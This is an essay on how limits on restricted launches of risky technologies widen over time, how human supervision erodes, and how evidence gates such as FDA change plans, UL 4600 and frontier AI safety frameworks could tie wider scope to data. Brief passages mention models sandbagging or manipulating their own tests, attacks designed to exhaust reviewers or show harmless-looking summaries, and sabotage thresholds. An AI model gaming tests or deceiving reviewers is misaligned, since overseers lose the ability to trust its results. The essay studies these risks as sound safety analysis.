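Competition seems to have contributed to the public launch of Fable 5. Anthropic defended the launch partly by comparing the model's risks with those of models already on the market.

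In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most of the benefit of automation disappears if a person has to approve every action. Either the person starts approving actions without really reviewing them, they say, or the product loses to a less safe one. Individual workers feel competitive pressure too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of how people oversee AI, one participant said that anyone who didn't use the tools would fall behind those who did.

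Driverless taxis are a poor fit, at least so far. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies and find that the more cautious did better: Waymo had the best safety record and led the industry, Cruise was about to shut down, and Uber had been forced to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety caused much of this difference. They place Tesla among the aggressive companies but leave its outcome open.

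Four companies are a small sample, and Cruise fell behind largely because California suspended its permits. Caution was an advantage because a regulator penalized carelessness. Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly agree, since they describe races to the bottom in steamboats, meatpacking and other industries that ended once regulation made companies bear the cost of poor safety. Their essay came out before Tesla launched Robotaxi, which is now a better test of their claim than Uber is.

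Competition doesn't explain what happened with Level 3 cars either. Mercedes and BMW were direct rivals and had permission to go faster, but both dropped their systems in 2026.

### Users who don't wait for permission

Many programmers were letting their coding agent run commands without approval well before Anthropic changed the default. It is less clear whether they preferred to work this way. Anthropic suggested that some experienced users were setting the product up as they liked, since the original default required them to approve everything. But according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users accept the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

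*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. In that case, a tool that learned its permissions from past approvals would take standing permission from requests a user approved only because they were tired.

Some people loosen their supervision deliberately. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* adjusted it to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One participant would not directly use the AI's output for important work but accepted it more readily when little was at stake. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking properly. The same person could loosen supervision deliberately in some situations and without noticing in others.

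Users can also move the official limit indirectly, because their inattention lowered the average-user standard that Anthropic applied in August.

Users can loosen a limit only if they have some control over it. A Waymo passenger can't send the car onto a freeway that is off limits to it, and a patient in Utah can't waive the doctor's review. Tesla drivers could use Autosteer on unsuitable roads only because Tesla had left that choice to them. So it makes sense to ask why a maker let users loosen a limit before blaming the users.

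### Supervision that wears away

A subtler explanation is that people gradually get worse at supervising a reliable machine, until removing the supervisors seems to make no difference. Researchers were studying this long before AI agents existed.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She drew on other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

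People's ability to keep watch fails first. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over from an automated system is difficult because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, but after monitoring for long enough may overshoot back and forth like an inexperienced one. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but in an emergency there is no time for this. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need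 a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

Her sharpest point is that if a company installed a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging which of its decisions to accept. She called checking them "an impossible task". That may be too strong for Utah, where doctors are qualified to judge the decisions they review, but it describes a novice supervising a coding agent very well.

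The harm formula shows how this could make a supervisor look unnecessary. Suppose a machine fails in 1% of uses and its supervisor catches 90% of the failures. Then 0.1% get through, and removing the supervisor would raise this tenfold. Now suppose the machine improves until it fails in only 0.1% of uses, but the supervisor grows inattentive and catches just 20%:

0.1% × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08%

The machine is ten times better, but the rate of uncaught failures has hardly changed because the supervisor has become less attentive and now catches only 20% of failures. Removing the supervisor would raise the uncaught rate only from 0.08% to 0.1%, but a supervisor who still caught 90% would have reduced it to 0.01%. Whether removal is reasonable therefore depends on whether anyone could have restored the supervisor's attention, and what that would have required.

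*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two related problems. Automation complacency appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's advice, which leads people to miss problems the machine didn't flag or to act on wrong advice. Both problems affected experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. If these findings are right, an owner's manual that tells drivers to pay attention is a very weak safeguard.

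Experiments with medical AI have produced similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, rating 45.5% of mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was right. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell further, from 79.7% to 19.8%.

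In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI gets worse during use. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

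The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 said afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. Half the participants had to classify each sound themselves before seeing the AI's answer, a common proposal for keeping people alert. Their unaided judgements stayed about equally good throughout, but many then deferred to the AI, and in the last block this group did worse than those who saw the AI's answer first.

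In the first block, the AI alone, at 90%, beat the physicians working with it, so a hospital could reasonably have concluded from that block that the physicians were making things worse. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, and the physicians were the only reason any answers were right. That is an extreme failure, and the last block also mismatched the sound and the picture, but a supervisor's value can lie almost entirely in handling failures that don't appear in a good record.

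In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. The person using an agent has to pursue their own goal, approve its actions and foresee the consequences, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read. They argue that long use also erodes the skills needed for supervision. Because companies train models on human feedback, they worry that careless approvals could reinforce behaviour that a careful reviewer would have stopped. This is a position paper, and the evidence on lost skills is thinner than the evidence on lost attention, though one participant in *Looks Fine to Me* described their coding skills as "getting rusty".

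Attackers may learn to exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work on attacks that could be designed to cause approval fatigue or to show the reviewer a harmless-looking summary. It also accepts Anthropic's more hopeful reading of its usage data, that experienced users change how they supervise but don't stop supervising.

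### How NASA got used to damage

Whole organisations can lose their caution too. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan compares the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. She had studied why NASA launched Challenger, and later worked on the staff of the board that investigated the loss of Columbia. NASA had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed Challenger's booster joints, and that foam was striking Columbia.

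Vaughan found that the warnings were much less clear at the time than in hindsight. When a flight with damage was followed by one with less or none, engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Some incidents looked too unusual to happen again, while others happened so often that they came to seem normal. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the shuttle could tolerate the damage. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance", a term that her 1996 book popularized, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

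She does not think the engineers were reckless. They stopped flights to repair other faults that were clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct. But schedules and budgets left little time or money to investigate an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to survive. The people responsible for safety also relied on the project teams for information, so a formal review passed the teams' conclusions upward without ever reversing them.

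NASA's clean record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. NASA declared the shuttle operational after four successful flights, which can't rule out a failure rate of about one in two at the usual 95% confidence level. Even the 24 successful launches before Challenger's last flight were consistent with a failure rate of nearly 12%.

Waymo partly followed this pattern in construction zones, resuming freeway rides after a software update only for its cars to repeat the mistake. But California could stop the rides without relying on Waymo's view of the risk, whereas NASA's safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority.

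Decaying supervision fits Claude Code best among the eight cases. Testers caught so few dangerous commands that replacing the testers with an automated reviewer looked like an improvement. The explanation doesn't fit Utah, where doctors initially declined to approve 9% of the renewals that the software recommended, so they were plainly still reading them. The plan to remove doctors from most renewals also predates the pilot.

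### Better technology

Sometimes the old limit is out of date. Jet engines failed far less often than the piston engines the 60-minute rule was based on, so keeping twin-engine jets close to airports would have cost airlines a lot and added little safety. The FAA could check this because it measured engine reliability directly.

Developers nearly always say their technology has improved, so the claim that improvement led them to loosen a limit needs a test. If it did, the limit should loosen after someone has measured the improvement. This was mostly true for airliners. Tesla, however, opened FSD to every buyer in North America by dropping a score that measured the drivers rather than the technology. Anthropic says better models were only part of the reason for Claude Code's longer runs.

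Capability and reliability also improve at different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between them the "capability-reliability gap". A system may complete a task in a demonstration years before it can do so dependably, so a higher score on difficult tasks is a weak reason to remove a limit imposed because of rare errors.

Better technology can be a reason for tighter limits on frontier models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding security flaws. A more reliable aircraft engine makes long flights safer, but a more capable model also makes successful misuse more damaging, and only better safeguards can offset that.

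### The case that limits last too long

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, however, that limits tend to hold in high-stakes work. They had compiled about 50 applications that guide decisions by making predictions about individuals, such as criminal risk or child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used modern AI methods. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee.

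One example is Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so the model had been learning from the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

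They add that the need for safety also slows learning. Chess software can improve by playing millions of games in a few hours, because losing does no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could expand each round of road testing only a little beyond the last. On this view, dangerous technologies normally spread through restricted launches, which are slow because regulators, courts and customers punish failure.

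Medicine offers some support. The follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cites a survey in which 12% of American doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing their decisions over to AI.

They also argue that a company can end case-by-case approval without losing control. It can audit a system periodically, monitor it for unusual behaviour, restrict its access or make its actions reversible. Removing a human reviewer is therefore not necessarily scope creep.

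The argument is strongest where institutions are strong, but a government can suspend them. Utah did so when it waived its licensing rules for Doctronic, and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene. Epic's tool also fits the argument poorly, because hospitals were already using it when its failures came to light. And people may not recognise high-stakes work. Programmers treated coding agents as office software, though a single command could destroy a live database.

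By November 2026 the same researchers were also criticising excessive caution. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and institutions to change more slowly. They say resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, protects the status quo at society's expense.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) estimates how many deaths waiting could cause. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, driverless cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, improve with use, and are about 90% safer by 2035. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070 the early launch has saved 1.1 million lives and the late one 580,000. Launching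 early saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures, and in most of them over the short term too.

Self-driving cars save few lives at first, but they improve with driving, which a ban on imperfect cars would prevent. The same reasoning applies to patients who run out of medicine while Utah checks its software. Each year of restriction harms people who are harder to identify than the victims of a crash.

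The model assumes that the cars are already safer than people on the day they go on sale, and Kalra and Groves acknowledge that nobody has an accepted way to establish this. Kalra's earlier RAND work put the distance needed to estimate a death rate to within 20% at 8.8 billion miles. Halving the margin of error takes four times the distance, or about 35 billion miles, and even that would barely distinguish a 10% improvement from none. Kalra also warns that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all, and thinks the right threshold lies somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder of a self-driving company, and said neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.)

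So this argument supports lowering the threshold for widening scope, but not removing it. It also applies more to some limits than to others. A cap on the number of cars slows all learning, but while California kept Waymo off freeways, the company could still learn from city streets and test on freeways with trained employees at the wheel.

### Launches that nobody studies

Eight cases can't show how often limits loosen. The limits widened at some point in seven of them, if a change in the law counts for Level 3 cars. Utah's renewals are the exception. Even if the eight were a random sample of all restricted launches, seven out of eight would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%.

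Well-known restricted launches overrepresent those whose limits were widened, because writers notice a product when it spreads, and a trial that stayed small or ended quietly gives them little to write about. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 restricted launches widen, and that one in ten of those becomes well known, compared with one in 100 of the others. There will be 30 well-known launches that widened and seven that didn't. Someone who studied only those 37 would conclude that 81% of launches widen, when the true figure is 30%.

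Honda's Level 3 sedans, the Stellantis system that never went on sale and Schwab's service with human planners are among the missing launches. They come up only briefly in the eight cases, as part of the history of something more successful, and there must be many others that aren't mentioned.

Expansions that went badly also attract attention, so the sample probably contains too many of them. Vaughan's work has this problem. She studied the O-rings and the foam because each destroyed a shuttle, but by her own account many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. NASA accepted most of those anomalies too, without an accident. Working backward from a disaster makes each tolerated fault look more dangerous than it would have seemed to a careful engineer at the time.

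Company records would be of limited help. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish, partly because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others. Tesla's crash data are uneven in the same way.

A useful rate must come from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. The lists of companies with Utah waivers or California driverless permits are suitable because every company on them had to apply. A researcher could record each company's limits on the day of approval and check every company again five years later, including any that had closed.

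## Rules that tie wider scope to new evidence

The FAA's engine-shutdown limits, Utah's phases and California's driverless permits all set requirements that a developer must meet before widening a launch, but the requirements are very different. Four criteria help to compare such rules: whether the rule names a measurement and a passing value, whether it requires data on the new scope, who checks the result, and whether someone can reverse the step if it goes badly. A rule is an evidence gate only if it meets both of the first two criteria. A gate can still work if only the developer checks the result, but outsiders then have to trust the company that profits from passing it.

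### Medical software: changes approved in advance

The FDA normally reviews a medical device again if its maker changes it in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Makers of AI software may want to retrain it several times a year, so the agency lets them describe future changes in their original application, in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

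A predetermined change control plan has three parts, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. The second part sets the condition for release by stating how the maker will test a new version and how well that version has to perform. If a version falls short, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the version.

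An early example is Caption Guidance, software that tells a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it with such a plan in February 2020, before issuing any guidance on these plans. In one study behind the application, eight nurses who weren't ultrasound specialists used the software, and five cardiologists judged their pictures. The FDA's rule for this type of software requires the maker to set out in advance the metrics and acceptance criteria for testing later changes. The maker could therefore improve the software's instructions to nurses under its plan, but a version that diagnosed heart disease by itself would have a new intended use and need a new application.

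This is the most complete gate among the existing rules, partly because it covers only modest steps. Its weak point is that the FDA checks the plan, but the maker runs the later tests and must judge whether a change fits the plan. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* reports that the guidance includes a flowchart to help with that decision.

### The EU's "substantial modification"

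The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, to assess each system before selling it. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider must repeat it after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the first assessment didn't plan for and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore document planned changes in its first assessment, in something like an FDA plan, and make them later without repeating the assessment.

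The definition could cover a change in supervision even when the software stays the same. For example, if a bank's software used to advise a loan officer and now rejects applicants by itself, the change may undermine the human oversight that the Act requires.

The rule is still incomplete as a gate. The Act requires providers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy without defining that level. Most providers of stand-alone systems assess their own compliance. The list of high-risk uses also omits investment advice and coding agents, so the rule wouldn't cover two of the eight cases.

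The high-risk rules also don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products. The delay gives a standards committee time to explain how providers can comply, and the committee's standards might supply some of the missing measurements. The Act exempts most systems on sale before the deadline until their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early with a wide scope.

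### Safety cases and the UL 4600 standard

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Koopman (2024), an engineer who works on automated vehicles, adds that the argument should be compelling, comprehensible and sound. The argument starts from a main claim, such as "these cars are acceptably safe on freeways", and divides it into smaller claims, for example that the cars recognise closed lanes, until each one is supported by evidence. Because the main claim specifies the use, a developer that widens the use has to change the argument and find evidence for the new parts.

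UL 4600, published in April 2020, is a 281-page American standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. It sets standards for the quality of the argument, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, and contains no driving test. Its clauses include more detailed points that a safety case should address, some mandatory and others only recommended. Some are labelled as pitfalls, or mistakes to avoid.

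Every safety case relies on assumptions that can fail when the environment changes, as *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) points out. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, which compare a claim with data from operation. Slides by Edge Case Research (2020), a firm where Koopman was chief technology officer, list questions to answer with these indicators, including whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether field data look as the developer expected.

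An example with invented numbers shows how an indicator could have helped Waymo on freeways. Suppose Waymo claims in its safety case that its cars enter at most one in 10,000 active lane closures. If the cars meet 500 closures in a week and enter two, the rate is 0.4%, or 40 times the claimed maximum. The claim is probably false, and the company learns this before anyone is hurt.

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson supports the same approach for industry in general. In *A systems approach*, she argues for deriving warning signs from the assumptions behind a system's safety, because accidents have more complex causes than a failed component.

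However, the developer chooses its own indicators and thresholds, and people tend to be convinced by the arguments they write for their own products. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment to counter this bias, but no US federal law requires companies to follow the standard.

### What frontier developers measure

The largest AI developers have written safety frameworks that work partly as gates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve of them before the 2026 revisions and found that capability thresholds were common. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without new safeguards, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

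Capability is a sensible trigger for rules on misuse, since a model that can't help with a weapon is harmless in that respect whoever has access. Capability works less well as a trigger for rules on autonomy. If a company lets an agent make payments that a person used to approve, the model's test scores stay the same, so the change can't trigger a capability threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties new assessments to increases in capability rather than to wider scope. A later version of a model needs a new assessment if it is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the case for accepting its risks. DeepMind still considers the scope of a deployment when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, and it may skip the assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers.

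OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also covers an existing model if the conditions of deployment change so much that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are letting customers retrain the model, releasing its files and adding significant new features. Removing a human approver could qualify, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has risk tiers for loss of control that refer to a model's "level of autonomy". Those tiers describe what a model is able to do alone, not what it is allowed to do.

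In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a rule that does depend on permissions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company monitors all use of its Astra model with tools, because Astra may have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. NASA's engineers, by contrast, kept flying while they were unsure about the O-rings.

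Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the clearest link to how much autonomy a model is given. Its July version lists "capability or usage" thresholds, one of which covers AI systems "that are highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and are capable enough to carry out serious sabotage. A company can cross that threshold by giving an existing model more access. If Anthropic uses an internal model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, it must also include that model in its published risk reports.

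At least one 2026 framework ties safeguards to how much people rely on a model, but its threshold doesn't put a number on "highly relied on" or "extensive access". When the threshold is met, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. Measurement is also getting harder. In February, Anthropic (2026) said that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

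Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' risks. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, though the trust can request a review at any time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, similarly criticises DeepMind's reliance on internal judgement.

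| Rule | Names a passing value? | Requires data on the new scope? | Who checks? | Can the step be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | yes, in each plan | yes, tests of the new version | FDA checks the plan, the maker runs the tests | the maker can restore the old version |
| EU substantial modification | not yet | yes, a new assessment of the changed system | often the provider | authorities can order a withdrawal |
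| UL 4600 | the developer sets its own | yes, evidence for each new claim | an independent assessor, if the developer follows the standard | indicators show when a claim has failed |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | for capability | if deployment conditions change significantly | an internal group advises, leadership decides | OpenAI reviews safeguards that seem to be failing |
| Anthropic's policy | not for granted autonomy | an argument, without a set amount of data | executives, with outside review in some cases | at Anthropic's discretion |

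The developers' frameworks also deal only with extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that deletes a customer's database falls far below that threshold, so the company that deploys it has to write its own rule for what evidence justifies wider scope.

### An illustration: from $50 refunds to $5,000

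The following gate and its numbers are invented for illustration. An online shop has an AI agent that can refund customers up to $50 on its own and passes larger requests to staff. The shop wants to raise the limit to $5,000.

The failures counted here are wrongful payments, meaning refunds that the shop's policy doesn't allow or that exceed what the customer is owed. Wrongful refusals need their own count and limit, because an agent that refused everyone would never make a wrongful payment.

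Next, the shop chooses a tolerable rate. It receives 20,000 requests a year for between $50 and $5,000, and decides that it can accept wrongful payments in up to 0.5% of them. By the rule of three, it needs n reviewed cases without a wrongful payment, where

3/n = 0.005, so n = 600

One sample from the whole range would be misleading, because most requests are near the bottom. If 5% of them exceed $2,000, a random 600 would include only about 30 that large, and 30 clean cases can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%. The shop therefore requires 600 cases in each of three bands:

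| Size of refund | Requests a year | Average request | Time to collect 600 | Yearly loss at a 0.5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 to $500 | 14,000 | $200 | 16 days | $14,000 |
| $500 to $2,000 | 5,000 | $1,000 | 6 weeks | $25,000 |
| $2,000 to $5,000 | 1,000 | $3,000 | 7 months | $15,000 |

Refunds under $50 can't supply these cases, because even 100,000 of them handled without an error would not establish a maximum failure rate for large ones. A $30 refund is usually for a late parcel or a missing item, while a $3,000 refund may depend on photographs of a damaged sofa. Few people would fake a photograph for $40, but more would for $4,000, so the higher limit also attracts kinds of fraud that are missing from the old record.

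The right evidence is fairly easy to collect because staff already handle the larger requests. For each request, the agent records the decision it would have made, and an employee decides without seeing it. A second employee then reviews every disagreement and a sample of the agreements, since the agent and the first employee may both have been wrong. If the shop finds one wrongful payment, it needs about 950 cases with no others. The shop should write this requirement into the gate in advance, or it could keep extending the sample until the result looks good.

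This trial can't show how customers will behave once they learn that software approves large refunds. After opening a band, staff therefore review 100 random decisions in it each month (all of them, in the top band). If three or more are wrongful payments, the limit automatically drops back to the previous band until the agent passes again. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, this would happen by chance in about 1.4% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, the limit would drop in 88% of months, but at 2% it would drop in only about a third.

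A monthly review is too slow if a trick spreads online overnight, so the shop also caps the agent's larger refunds at a total of $60,000 a day, about twice what customers request on an average day. When the agent reaches the cap, staff take over. This works only if the shop still employs enough people who know how to handle large refunds, so the gate should specify a minimum number.

### Gaming, delay and unforeseen failures

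A company can pass such a gate without having a safe product. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 0.5% has a 5% chance of getting through 600 cases without a failure. If the shop tries ten slightly different versions with that rate, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The gate should therefore count failed attempts too.

Frontier models may distort the results of their own tests. OpenAI's framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use, and Anthropic warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

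Developers can also change the standard. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, though most of the changes were small. OpenAI's framework lets it relax safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. These are good reasons to let an outsider control the standard and check the data, but weak reasons to have no standard at all, since a company without one can widen scope without any evidence.

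Gates also add delay and expense. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors, and it paused one kind of training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. For very rare failures, a gate based on counting may be impossible to pass, so a developer has to rely on other evidence, such as a safety case, or limit the damage each failure can do.

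But a well-designed gate can be faster than the alternative. An FDA plan replaces several applications with one. In the refund example, the shop could hand over 70% of the larger requests after 16 days instead of waiting seven months for the rest.

The hardest objection to answer is that a gate counts only the failures its designers thought of. The refund agent might pay the right amount to the right person but reveal another customer's address in the same message. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation could notice this, if the review form has room for unlisted problems. UL 4600's question about whether field data look as expected can also help catch such problems. Limits on total damage help too, because they don't require anyone to predict the cause. The shop's daily cap would stop a fraud nobody had imagined, if the fraud was large enough to reach the cap.
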